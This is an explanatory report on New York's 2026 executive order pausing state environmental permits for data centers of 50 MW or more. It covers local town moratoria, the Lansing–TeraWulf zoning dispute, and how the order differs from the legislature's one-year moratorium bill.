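# New York's 2026 Statewide Moratorium on Large Data Centers

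## What large data centers are and who approves them in New York

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which told the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to pause certain environmental permits for data centers able to draw at least 50 megawatts (MW) of electricity. Hochul spoke of a pause of up to one year, but the order has no fixed end date. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service (DPS), the state's utility agency, finishes studying the industry's effects, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). No other state had done this. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a struggling former mill town. Lawmakers in at least a dozen states had proposed moratoriums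 but made little progress, according to Izaguirre (2026) in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*. The order also went against President Donald Trump's warnings to states not to regulate the AI industry. In Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale Data Centers*, Darrell West, who researches technology policy at the Brookings Institution, called New York a "trendsetter state" that others might follow.

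### What a data center does

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store and process data for people elsewhere. When someone opens a web page, the request travels over fiber-optic cable to a server in a data center, which usually sends the page back in less than a tenth of a second. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, describes racks of servers with ordinary processors for general tasks and graphics processing units (GPUs) for the heavy computation of AI, along with backup generators for power outages and cooling equipment. The generators and cooling equipment matter more than the servers for the New York order because generators burn fuel and cooling can use a lot of water, and the state regulates both.

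AI has made these buildings larger. Training a model on billions or even trillions of data points takes enormous numbers of GPUs, and answering millions of users day and night takes additional GPUs. This many GPUs need heavy electrical equipment and often liquid cooling, in which chilled fluid runs directly to the chips. Companies increasingly find it easier to provide these at a few very large sites than at many small ones. Scott puts a typical company-owned data center at 5 to 10 MW and a very large one at about 100 MW. He cites an industry forecast that the average American data center will grow from 40 MW in 2025 to 60 MW by 2028.

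The industry calls the largest data centers "hyperscale", but definitions vary. Scott applies the term to buildings with at least 5,000 servers and 100,000 square feet of floor space. Governor Hochul's office defines it by electricity instead, using it for data centers of 50 MW or more.

### What 50 megawatts means

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which electricity is used, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). The average American household uses 10,791 kilowatt-hours a year, according to the federal figure that Scott uses, or an average of 1.23 kilowatts. A data center that draws 50 MW (50,000 kilowatts) around the clock therefore uses as much electricity as roughly 40,600 homes. This comparison uses a national average rather than a New York one, and a center that runs below its maximum for part of the day would match fewer homes.

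The New York law firm Cuddy & Feder estimates in *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* that a center of this size typically covers at least 150,000 square feet. Developers and data vendors do not always count megawatts the same way. Cleanview's *Data centers in New York* explains that a site's power capacity is all the power it can draw from the grid, while its IT capacity is only the share that reaches the servers and chips. A site with 45 MW of IT capacity could therefore draw more than 50 MW with cooling.

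The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, also uses 50 megawatts to define a "large load", meaning a customer with very high demand. FERC's category includes factories as well as data centers, but the New York order does not cover factories.

### The industry New York already has

New York has a fair number of data centers but few big ones. Foley & Lardner counts more than 130. Scott counts 134 as of February 2026, with more than 50 around New York City and 28 in Buffalo. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, used the same industry directory as Scott in the same month and found 148 in operation. The counts vary because there is no agreed definition of what to include. Figures from another data firm, Aterio, published in Axios' *Virginia data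 center boom faces Texas competition* (2026), are lower for both Virginia and Texas. Virginia ranks first in all the counts, and New York is well behind Texas.

| Count, early 2026 | New York | Virginia | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers (Scott) | 134 | 570 | 407 |
| In operation (Seets and Radde) | 148 | 398 | 296 |
| Planned or under construction (Seets and Radde) | 6 | 287 | 170 |
| In operation (Axios) | not given | 319 | 212 |

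One data center can draw a hundred times the power of another, so counting buildings makes New York's industry look larger relative to Virginia's than it is. Virginia has fewer than three times as many operating centers as New York, by Seets and Radde's count, but the gap is about seventeenfold when measured in electricity. Inside Climate News, citing the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports 11,275 MW in operation in Virginia at the end of 2025 and 657 MW in the New York–New Jersey market. This comparison is rough because the second figure includes New Jersey and may leave out sites in upstate New York, but it fits Izaguirre's observation that the state has not so far been a destination for the biggest centers. Inside Climate News also reports that four hyperscale centers already operate in New York, but gives no source for the figure.

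The large proposals are mostly upstate, where developers find fairly cheap power, disused industrial sites and plenty of fresh water. Data centers in New York City tend to be "vertical", in Scott's word, and serve as hubs where networks meet. TeraWulf expected its complex in Somerset, Niagara County, to reach 500 MW by late 2026, ten times the order's threshold, and Cleanview lists two campuses in the state planned at 1 GW or more. By May 2026, developers had asked for nearly 12 GW of grid connections. That seems high given that Seets and Radde count only six planned centers, though requesting a connection commits a developer to much less than a building site does. The order mainly affects data centers that might be built and has hardly any effect on existing ones.

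### Who has to say yes

New York has no specific permit for data centers. Scott describes the same arrangement across most of the country, with governments treating data centers as industrial or commercial buildings under their ordinary zoning, building and utility rules, and no single federal law governing where they go. By contrast, under a 2024 law, one office within DPS runs a consolidated permitting process for large renewable energy projects in New York. A data center developer must get separate approvals from separate bodies, so a state can pause data centers only through the permits that a particular project needs.

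The town usually decides first whether its zoning allows a data center on the site, and then reviews the site plan. Most zoning codes predate the industry, so the decision can depend on which existing category a data center resembles. In Lansing, on Cayuga Lake, TeraWulf leased a former coal plant with access to 400 MW of power. Code officers ruled in October 2025 that the town's industrial zone did not allow data centers. The company replied that its main purpose was "scientific and educational research". The zoning board rejected that argument but classed the project as a "general processing facility", which let it proceed to the planning board. The order does not affect any of these local decisions. Trinity Consultants, in *New York Pauses NYSDEC Permitting with First Moratorium for Large Data Centers* (2026), lists land use, site plan and special use approvals among those that continue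 separately.

Industrial development agencies (IDAs) are local public bodies that offer tax breaks to attract employers, but a tax break does not give a developer permission to build. For one project in Genesee County, the developer STREAM US Data Centers has asked for $462.5 million in sales tax exemptions and $9 million in mortgage tax exemptions. IDAs can also reduce property taxes, and state law separately exempts data center equipment from sales tax.

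The order works through DEC, which issues the state's air, water and wetland permits. A large data center may need several of these permits because its backup generators emit pollutants, its cooling may take water from a lake or river and return some of it warmer or dirtier, and its construction can disturb wetlands. Scott cites an estimate that a hyperscale center uses 5 million gallons of water a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people.

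The order pauses only discretionary DEC permits, those that the department may grant, condition or refuse on its own judgment. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) notes that registrations remain available, as does coverage under existing general permits for water discharges, which set standard conditions for a whole category of activity. An air registration is much less demanding than a Title V permit, which large sources of air pollution need and which JD Supra's *DEC Policy Addresses Projects in Disadvantaged Communities* gives as an example of a major DEC application. A data center that bought town water and kept its generators' emissions low enough for a registration might never need a discretionary permit, so the pause would not affect it. It is doubtful that many projects above 50 MW could do this, given how much backup power they need.

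### The grid connection

Getting electricity is a separate process, and a slow one for most large projects. The developer deals with the local utility and, for projects above a certain size, with the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's high-voltage grid. NYISO studies new customers of more than 10 MW that connect at 115 kilovolts or above, and those of 80 MW or more that connect at a lower voltage, according to *Load Interconnection Process* (Stuart, 2026), a presentation by its manager of reliability studies. The utility handles the rest under its own procedures. A 60 MW data center on a lower-voltage line would therefore exceed the order's threshold but not require a NYISO study.

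NYISO's study estimates how the new demand would affect grid reliability. It is informational and not binding, and it does not examine whether the state will have enough power plants to supply the project, which Stuart lists as a weakness of the process. The utility then does a second study to determine the necessary equipment and its cost, and the developer signs an agreement with the utility alone. According to National Grid's *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections*, the company asks for about 10 percent of the total project cost before engineering and design can go forward, and deducts the payment from the developer's final bill if the project proceeds.

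On June 18, 2026, federal regulators at FERC ordered NYISO to justify its rules for this process or change them. According to Gilbraith and Stuart (2026), in *Large Load FERC Show Cause Order*, FERC was concerned that the study is not mandatory, and that other customers could pay for grid upgrades if a large customer uses less power than it forecast or never arrives. Latitude Media reported in *FERC to grid operators* that FERC declined to assert federal jurisdiction over reforming the process. NYISO aims to file new rules around March 2027, according to Day Pitney's *NEPOOL Counsel Memo RA Informational Reports Summary*, so the current rules will probably stay in place for much of the moratorium.

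The Public Service Commission (PSC), which DPS serves as staff, regulates utilities and decides how they recover their costs. It applies a "beneficiary pays" principle, under which whoever needs a grid upgrade pays for it. It does not license customers. The PSC's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026) notes that state law requires a utility to supply any building within 100 feet of its lines once the applicant has applied in writing and paid. The PSC may require applicants farther away to pay for materials and installation as well. The order also opened a proceeding on whether data centers should face stricter terms.

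The order's stated policy is that everyday New Yorkers should not pay for the grid upgrades that large loads require. Those costs arise when a project connects to the grid, where utilities have a duty to serve and the state has no data center permit to withhold. The order's main tool is instead a pause that works through air, water and wetland permits. This tool fits the policy awkwardly because a project's need for those permits depends on its generators, cooling and site, and only loosely on how much it would add to electricity bills.

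### Environmental review

Most of these decisions are subject to the State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA), which requires state and local agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. SEQRA is Article 8 of the state's Environmental Conservation Law. DEC's latest amendments to the SEQRA regulations, which deal partly with disadvantaged communities, took effect on June 12, 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *NYSDEC Adopts Revisions to SEQRA Review*).

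The most extensive study under SEQRA is an environmental impact statement, which usually covers a single project. A generic environmental impact statement (GEIS) covers a whole class of projects. The order directs DPS to prepare a GEIS on data centers, and the pause lasts until DPS has submitted the final version and a formal statement of its findings. Cuddy & Feder warns that such reviews can take a long time and that there is generally no deadline for the findings.

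## How New York towns paused data centers before the state did

Towns, cities and villages in New York control their own zoning, so they could delay data centers without waiting for the state. Most that did so used a moratorium, a local law that stops a municipality from accepting or approving one kind of application for a fixed time while it writes permanent rules. The two earliest known local pauses on data centers date from July 2024, two years before Hochul's order. Most of the others came in May and June 2026. On June 4, 2026, the state legislature passed its own moratorium, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop DEC for one year from issuing permits to data centers of 20 MW or more. Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill when she issued her order.

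### Which places acted before July 14, 2026

Shortly after the order, the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) counted 17 New York municipalities with a moratorium or a permanent zoning restriction on data centers. Two of them, East Greenbush and Brookhaven, acted on July 15 and 16, so the number before the order was probably 15 or fewer. At about the same time, Cuddy & Feder counted at least 20 communities with active moratoria and two more with local laws pending. The firm does not name the communities, so the difference between the two counts is hard to explain. Any count from that summer was soon out of date. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a national survey of pauses on data centers and energy projects, found that local governments were adopting, extending or replacing them almost weekly.

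The table lists the eight moratoria from before July 14 that the Institute describes. Some details for Dryden and Oneonta come from *New York Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory.

| Place (county) | Adopted | Length | Coverage | Project that prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town of Dryden (Tompkins) | July 31, 2024 | 18 months | Data centers and commercial cryptocurrency mines | New York Metro Cloud's proposal in Freeville |
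| City of North Tonawanda (Niagara) | July 2024, extended June 2026 | 2 years, then 1 more | New data centers and cryptocurrency mines; the extension also bars expansions | Digi Power X's plan to convert a cryptocurrency mine |
| Town of Lysander (Onondaga) | May 7, 2026 | 6 months | New data centers | Ranalli data center |
| Town of Oneonta (Otsego) | May 2026 | 1 year | Data centers and cryptocurrency mines; the draft exempted low-power uses | Eco-Yotta's request to rezone farmland |
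| Town of Perth (Fulton) | June 4, probably 2026 | 1 year | All data centers | None reported |
| Town of Bethlehem (Albany) | June 24, 2026 | 1 year | Not reported | None reported |
| Town of East Fishkill (Dutchess) | June 25, 2026 | 3 years | Data centers | 1 Gig Data Center |
| Town of Clay (Onondaga) | Late June 2026 | 1 year | Data center permits | None; growth around Micron's chip campus |

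The date of Perth's vote is uncertain because the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) gives the year as 2025 but lists it among developments since May 2026.

The published accounts don't mention a megawatt threshold for any of the eight local laws. If the laws have none, they apply much more broadly than the order, which has a 50 MW threshold, or the bill. Cuddy & Feder objects to this breadth, arguing that many towns have covered smaller data centers of a type that has existed for decades.

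Several other places acted without adopting a moratorium. The Town of Allegany in Cattaraugus County permanently banned data centers in June 2026, though not in response to a particular project. St. Lawrence County passed a resolution on June 1 that affirmed local authority over siting and urged its municipalities to consider moratoria. Auburn's city council passed a resolution on July 9 and sent it to the governor, but CNY Signal (2026) noted that it "binds no one". Lansing, which many accounts of the dispute mention first, had no moratorium. Its board proposed one in 2025 and then withdrew it.

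### How a town adopts a moratorium

Lysander, near Syracuse, went from first vote to final vote in three weeks. The dates come from the Town of Lysander's *Data Center Moratorium Updates* (2026):

1. On April 16, 2026, the town board voted 4–0 to let the town attorney draft a moratorium.
2. On April 24 the board referred the draft, Local Law No. 4, to the Onondaga County Planning Board and the town's own planning board for recommendations. It also voted to advertise a public hearing.
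3. On April 27 the town planning board recommended approval, 5–0.
4. On May 7 the town held the hearing. It limited comments to the six-month pause itself and excluded the pros and cons of data centers.

The board approved the law unanimously that night, in front of more than 350 residents. The law still had to be filed with the New York Secretary of State.

The Town of Hamden (2026), in Delaware County, for example, posted a draft moratorium law in May. Hamden relied on its power to adopt local laws under Article IX of the state constitution and the Municipal Home Rule Law. The draft begins by finding that the town wrote its comprehensive plan and land use rules without data centers in mind and needs time to study them. For 12 months, the town would accept no applications for "commercial data centers", which the draft defines by purpose rather than size. An applicant facing extraordinary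 hardship could ask the town board for a variance. The board would have to hold a hearing on at least five days' notice and decide within 30 days after the hearing closed. The law would take effect when filed with the state.

### What courts ask of a moratorium

Cuddy & Feder lists what New York courts consider when someone challenges a moratorium. The moratorium must last for a reasonable and definite time, serve a valid public purpose, and address a situation that burdens the public at large. The municipality must have followed the procedure for adopting a local law. A moratorium is meant to preserve the status quo while a town studies and changes its zoning, so a town that does no planning in the meantime has trouble justifying the pause. These factors are a useful way to compare the towns, though the firm is not neutral. It calls data centers "critical infrastructure" and suspects that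 many of the moratoria are really bans adopted under public pressure.

Clay looks well placed because its pause lasts one year and was not prompted by a particular developer. The town is also working with Onondaga County, which has committed $500,000 to study whether hyperscale data centers are feasible there.

North Tonawanda is more exposed to a legal challenge because its extension brings the total to three years. Mayor Austin Tylec can point to real planning work, since WBEN's *North Tonawanda Extends Moratorium on Data Centers* reported a review of the whole city's zoning code. But Tylec also said, "We do not want to become a data center city," which a developer's lawyer could cite as evidence that the city had made up its mind. The timing could also count against the city, because the council voted a week after the planning commission heard the proposal to convert the cryptocurrency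 mine, according to WKBW's *North Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium extension amid AI facility concerns*.

A developer could use that sort of timing to argue that a law targets one applicant rather than a public problem. Developers could argue this in many places, since at least five of the eight moratoria in the table followed a specific proposal. The argument would be unusually easy to make in the Town of Tonawanda (a separate municipality from North Tonawanda), which adopted a moratorium in August 2026. Supervisor John Flynn opened the hearing by saying, "There is only one application for a data center here", according to BTPM's *Tonawanda Town Board passes data center moratorium* (2026). Still, towns usually discover a gap in their zoning through a proposal. A court seems unlikely to strike down a moratorium for its timing alone if the town was visibly working on new rules.

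East Fishkill's three-year pause is the longest the Rockefeller Institute found. Supervisor D'Alessandro said it would give the town time to adjust its zoning and wait for statewide laws, News 12 (2026) reported. Revising zoning is a standard reason for a pause, but waiting for the legislature is a weaker one because the town does not control when that wait ends. By the time of the vote, the data center proposal was also no longer in the grid operator NYISO's queue of projects seeking a connection, according to WAMC's *East Fishkill passes 3-year data center freeze* (2026). That makes a long emergency pause somewhat harder to defend.

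Developers can also challenge how officials adopted a moratorium. In North Carolina, the company ECO TIP West sued over Chatham County's moratorium and alleged that it came out of "closed-door" discussions among officials, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

Dryden used its pause to write new rules. Its board adopted the 18-month moratorium after New York Metro Cloud proposed a facility that the zoning code did not address. The town drafted an extension as the moratorium neared its end, but on February 19, 2026, it adopted permanent zoning instead. The new code defines data centers and cryptocurrency mines and leaves them off the chart of allowed uses, which effectively bans them. In WSKG's *Dryden says no to data centers, cryptocurrency mines* (2026), Deputy Supervisor Dan Lamb called Dryden the first town in New York to ban both. Because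 the code defines these uses, Dryden avoids the dispute over zoning categories that neighboring Lansing had.

### Lansing's dispute with TeraWulf

Lansing was rewriting its zoning in 2025 when TeraWulf proposed a data center at the former coal plant on Cayuga Lake. The town board drafted a 365-day pause on most large development, not only data centers, and held a hearing on September 24. One official argued that developers had "every incentive to rush projects forward under the current code", according to Tompkins Weekly's *Lansing officials defend proposed construction pause*. The standard argument for a moratorium is that, without one, the prospect of new rules speeds up the projects they are meant to control.

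Assemblymember Anna Kelles, a sponsor of the state moratorium legislation, backed the pause and opposed the project. TeraWulf replied that she had made "several inaccurate statements" about both, in a letter the Town of Lansing published in *Comments received 10.16.2025* (2025).

On November 5, the Lansing Town Board considered dropping its proposed moratorium but amended it instead. Two weeks later, it voted unanimously to withdraw the proposal without further discussion, according to Tompkins Weekly's *Town of Lansing drops proposed moratorium on large-scale development*. The pause would probably have stalled TeraWulf's data center, according to WSKG's *Lansing Town Board withdraws moratorium* (2025). A TeraWulf representative thanked the board for its vote. Doug Boles, who co-owns a construction company in Lansing, called the moratorium a "massive waste of time" because the town already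 had checks and balances, as The Cornell Daily Sun's *Lansing Board Withdraws Ordinance That Would Have Stalled TeraWulf Data Center* (2025) reported.

The old zoning code therefore still applied in December, when the zoning board issued its "general processing" ruling by a 3–2 vote. The ruling meant TeraWulf did not need a use variance, which is permission to use land in a way that zoning forbids. Two local groups, FLX Strong and Cayuga Lake Environmental Action Now, sued in January 2026 to overturn the ruling, according to *Groups sue Lansing zoning board over data center ruling* (2026). They filed an Article 78 petition, New York's procedure for challenging a public body's decision. A judge has since let the case go forward, 607NewsNow reported. By June, more than 20,000 people, over 17,000 of them New Yorkers, had signed a petition against the project.

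The town board then moved toward a ban. By the end of September, most members doubted that they could regulate the industry acceptably, according to *Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point* (2026). TeraWulf went to court before the board could vote, alleging that the town had mishandled its public records requests and broken open-meetings rules, according to *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026).

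On November 18, 2026, the Lansing town board voted 3–2 to prohibit data centers and cryptocurrency mines, but three votes may not be enough to pass the ban. Under Section 265 of New York's Town Law, a zoning amendment normally needs a simple majority. If the owners of at least 20 percent of the affected land sign a protest, it needs three-fourths of the board, which in Lansing means four votes out of five. TeraWulf's community engagement representative submitted such a protest at the hearing the night before and said the signers owned more than 20 percent, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026). Town lawyers were still checking the signatures when the board voted. The threshold is based on acreage rather than the number of people, which FLX Strong calls undemocratic. One of its members said "Land does not vote, people do" in readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026).

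Hamden's draft may offer a way around this rule. It would supersede Sections 261 to 285 of the Town Law for as long as the moratorium lasts, and on its face that includes Section 265. A court might not accept such a broad clause.

As of December 2, the protest could still leave Lansing's board one vote short of passing the ban, according to *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026). Both members who voted no, Judy Drake and Christine Montague, said they preferred a temporary pause and more work on regulation. If the ban fails, a moratorium like the one the town abandoned a year earlier may get four votes.

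### Who should decide

Hochul had suggested leaving decisions about data centers to municipalities, according to *NY Just Passed a Moratorium on Data Centers*, a Change.org petition urging her to sign the bill. The campaigners replied that rural planning boards "made up of volunteers" were no match for billion-dollar technology companies and their lawyers, and that towns fighting data centers had been asking the state to step in.

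In April 2026, the town board of Enfield, near Lansing, considered a *Resolution in support of a 3 Year Moratorium on Data Center Siting* (2026). The resolution backed an earlier, three-year version of the state moratorium and cited community-wide concerns about TeraWulf's project. Neither Enfield nor neighboring Dryden has any say over zoning in Lansing, so Dryden's ban could not stop a data center there.

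Other local officials wanted to keep the decision themselves. Perth's supervisor, Greg Fagan, cited local control and energy use as reasons for the town's moratorium. Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, made the general case for local control in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026), arguing that local communities can have "the most specific conversations around tradeoffs and benefits."

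The record up to July 2026 only partly supports the campaigners' claim. Lysander's part-time government stopped a 300 MW proposal in three weeks, and East Fishkill's board voted unanimously to freeze a 1,000 MW one. Small towns can evidently pass a moratorium when residents are united. Permanent rules are harder, and the imbalance is easier to see there. Lansing has faced a lawsuit over its records and a landowner protest from one company, as well as a separate lawsuit from residents who think the town gave that company too much.

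A better argument for state action is that towns cannot set electricity rates, which the PSC sets, and the cost of new grid equipment can fall on customers far outside their borders. Auburn's council warned that demand from data centers could push up household bills. A town can weigh noise, traffic and the look of a site better than an agency in Albany can, but it also collects the property taxes and any payments from the developer, so its board has reason to approve a project that leaves the wider region worse off.

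D'Alessandro in East Fishkill and Laurie Hemmings, one of the three Lansing board members who voted for the ban, both wanted time for state law to catch up, but the towns were not asking the state to take over their zoning.

### What the order changed for the towns

The order pauses only state permits, so towns can still adopt their own moratoria. A project that needs only local permits may escape the state's pause, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). TeraWulf says the order will not stop its Lansing project, as *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) reported. Opponents there had hoped for the bill, which had a lower threshold, and saw the order as both a win and a disappointment, according to Rochester Beacon's *Data center opponents see executive order as partial win* (2026).

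This may be why towns kept passing moratoria after July 14. East Greenbush adopted a six-month pause the next day. Brookhaven adopted an 18-month pause on July 16, Long Island's first, as opposition grew to a proposed center in Yaphank (MacGowan, 2026, *Brookhaven Town OKs 18-month AI data center moratorium*). The Town of Tonawanda set its threshold at 20 MW, the same as the bill's, so its moratorium covers projects too small for the order. Islip's board voted unanimously for a pause until February 28, 2028 (Kmack, 2026, *Islip Town Board sets 18-month ban on new data centers in community*).

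The state pause ends when DPS completes its environmental study, but each local pause runs for its own term. East Fishkill's lasts until about the middle of 2029, so a project there could become eligible for state permits and still be unable to get a decision from the town. Unless the town extended it, Lysander's six-month pause would have expired in early November 2026, leaving the state pause as the main obstacle there.

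A local moratorium can also exempt the project that residents care about most. The one that Orangetown, in Rockland County, adopted in August 2026 does not apply to DataBank's plans for a second data center because they were already before the planning board, according to *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium* (Guerra, 2026).

The order told Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, to write a Community Investment Framework, guidance to help localities willing to host a data center negotiate benefits with developers. The framework will not override local permitting, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026). It will include a sample agreement and recommended contributions, which would give a part-time board a starting point other than the developer's offer. But according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community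 Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026), it is unclear whether the state will ever write the framework into its regulations. Unless it does, towns will have to negotiate for those terms.

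## Why the governor issued an order instead of signing the bill

The legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act nearly six weeks before Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, so she already had a way to impose a statewide pause. Her office said an order would be faster, but the bill would have taken effect as soon as she signed it, so speed can't be the whole reason. The bill would also have set permanent rules on electricity rates, renewable energy and wages in state law, and the order let Hochul start a pause without accepting them. As of December 2, 2026, she had neither signed nor vetoed the bill.

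### From a three-year proposal to a one-year bill

State Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles introduced the original proposal (S9144 in the Senate, A10141 in the Assembly) on February 6, 2026, according to Food & Water Watch's *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026). It would have paused new data centers for three years and barred both state and local permits. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, organized much of the campaign for it. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Queens Democrat who chairs the Senate's technology committee, joined as a main sponsor and held a rally at the Capitol on May 13.

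Food & Water Watch's *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) shows that supporters were still calling for a three-year moratorium on the afternoon of June 1. The one-year bill appeared late that night, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*. Gonzalez and Assemblymember Didi Barrett sponsored it. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the bill a compromise with the advocates who wanted three years, WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported.

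Heastie also called it "more of an omnibus bill". Gonzalez's announcement on the State Senate website lists its parts: the Krueger moratorium, three of her own bills on sustainability, costs and energy, another senator's rules on water use, and a third senator's requirements for modernizing the grid. Supporters therefore gave up two years of the pause and the bar on local permits but gained permanent rules. The one-year bill sets many of the protective rules itself, while the three-year proposal would have had the state write them during the pause.

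Lawmakers had just enough time to meet New York's constitutional requirement that a bill generally be on their desks in its final form for three days before a vote. On June 4, the last day of the session, the Senate passed the bill 44–16 and the Assembly passed it 102–39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The Senate substituted the Assembly's version for its own that day, so the bill can be tracked as A11560.

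Bloomberg Government's *New York Moving One-Year Pause on Data Centers* (2026) reported on June 2 that Hochul had "not supported a moratorium outright". Heastie said that lawmakers had been talking with the governor's office about the proposal and that she knew of the plan to pass it quickly. Campaigners complained after the vote that she wanted to leave the matter to municipalities.

### What the bill would do that the order does not

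The order is narrower than the bill, as DLA Piper notes in *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The table compares the law firm's account of the order with the bill's text published by the New York State Senate.

| | The bill | The order |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data center | 20 MW for the pause, 5 MW for the renewable energy and labor rules | 50 MW |
| What the pause stops | Every kind of DEC approval, including registrations | Discretionary DEC permits |
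| When the pause ends | One year after the bill takes effect | When DPS submits its final GEIS and findings |
| Who studies the industry | DEC, with a final report due within 18 months | DPS, with no fixed deadline |
| Projects spared | Those under construction when the bill takes effect; renewals and changes of existing permits | Those whose applications DEC had found complete before the order |
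| Utility rates | Separate rate classes for electricity, gas and water, in force by June 1, 2030 | DPS must consider ways to protect other customers |
| Renewable electricity | One third from 2030, two thirds from 2035, 90 percent from 2040 | No required share |
| Public hearings | One in the host community at least three months before any permit, and at least five around the state on the report | A hearing on the GEIS |
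| Labor | Prevailing wages or a union project agreement, apprenticeships, American iron and steel | Suggested terms for local negotiations |
| Host communities | Developers must pay for home energy equipment and local infrastructure | Guidance for localities that negotiate with developers |

The bill has a lower threshold than the order, and it also bars DEC's air registrations. A data center of 20 MW or more therefore could not avoid the bill's pause by keeping its generators' emissions low, as it might under the order.

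The two measures also exempt different projects. A developer who had not yet broken ground can still get a permit under the order if DEC had found the application complete by July 14, but the bill would stop that developer. The bill exempts projects already under construction. The order does not, so it could stop such a project if it needs another DEC permit.

The order exempts facilities used for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. DLA Piper says the bill does too, but the bill's exclusion clause covers only facilities that a public research institution owns, operates or otherwise controls and uses for research. The bill therefore might not exempt a private hospital or a manufacturer with a 20 MW data center.

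Several of the bill's rules would apply to existing data centers, which the order hardly affects. Its required shares of renewable power would apply to "every data center" with a peak load of 5 MW or more, and an independent party would have to verify compliance each year. Operators would also have to generate as much renewable power on site as feasible. The bill directs a state energy authority to set efficiency goals within a year and gives operating centers two years to meet them.

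A rate class is a group of customers who pay for service on the same terms. The bill would require each utility to create one for large data centers and charge it the full cost of serving them, including new equipment and administration. The PSC could not approve a utility's request to change its rates until the utility had proposed this class. Most utilities ask for new rates every few years, so this would be an effective way to make them comply.

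Developers would also have to fund a program in each host community. It could pay for heat pumps, solar panels and batteries in residents' homes, or for broadband, drinking water systems and noise reduction. The PSC would decide how much each developer owed, taking into account the community's preferences and the data center's expected use of power and water.

### The bill's pause would end before its study is due

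The bill's moratorium lasts one year, but DEC has up to 18 months to finish the environmental report. If Hochul signed the bill on December 31, 2026, DEC could start issuing permits again at the end of 2027, and the report might not appear until the end of June 2028. Developers could get permits during those six months without meeting any new standards the report might recommend.

DEC could finish early, but the bill makes that difficult. The department would have to take public comments on a draft for at least 120 days and hold hearings in at least five regions. The report would have to cover electricity, water, land, pollution, electronic waste and public subsidies, and include noise measurements taken up to half a mile from each site. An 18-month study would fit into a three-year pause, so the mismatch may be left over from the compromise.

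The order avoids this gap by tying its pause to the review, which Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, found encouraging. But the order sets no minimum length, so a quick review would mean a short pause. Climate Families NY's *Gov. Hochul*, a call to a December rally, accuses the governor of hurrying the process with a "shoddy environmental review that would end the moratorium". The group is campaigning for the bill and doesn't say what is wrong with the review, but it is right about the incentive to hurry, because the state controls how long the pause lasts by how fast it completes the review.

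The bill's text does not cancel the order. If Hochul signed the bill, the two pauses would run at the same time, and a new 60 MW project would have to wait until both ended. A new 30 MW project would only have to wait for the bill's one-year pause to end.

### The governor's explanation

*Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports two reasons Hochul's office gave for the order. She wanted to answer residents' concerns more quickly, and her office expected that working through the legislation with the leaders of both houses would take time. The office added that the order did not rule out her signing the bill.

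The first reason depends on the second. The bill's last section makes it effective immediately, so if Hochul had accepted it as written, she could have asked the legislature to send it to her in June and started the pause several weeks sooner than the order did. Changing the bill would have taken time, because New York governors often sign a bill only after legislative leaders agree to amend it in the next session, and those negotiations can take months. The claim that an order was faster therefore makes sense if Hochul wanted a pause but objected to other parts of the bill.

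Her office did not tell Hughes which parts those were. The order gives some indication, since it keeps the pause and the study but turns most of the bill's requirements into guidance or questions for agencies. Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* reported that the Business Council of New York State had attacked the bill's "expansive and unworkable mandates". Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, worried about construction jobs lost during the 12-month freeze, which the order kept, but did not oppose anything else in the bill.

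Hochul can also amend or withdraw an order herself if the review turns out badly or a large employer threatens to go elsewhere, whereas changing a statute would take another vote of the legislature.

### The election

Hochul signed the order 16 weeks before she was up for re-election. Bloomberg Government described Democratic legislators as anxious to address voters' concerns about data centers before November, even as state leaders promoted the economic benefits. Residents feared higher electricity bills, and a pause was a visible response that cost the state budget little.

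It also set her apart from her Republican opponent, Nassau County Executive Bruce Blakeman. In June, Blakeman said he would oppose a moratorium because it was "too broad" and made New York less competitive with other states. He wanted to judge applications individually and let willing communities go ahead if developers offered them good enough terms.

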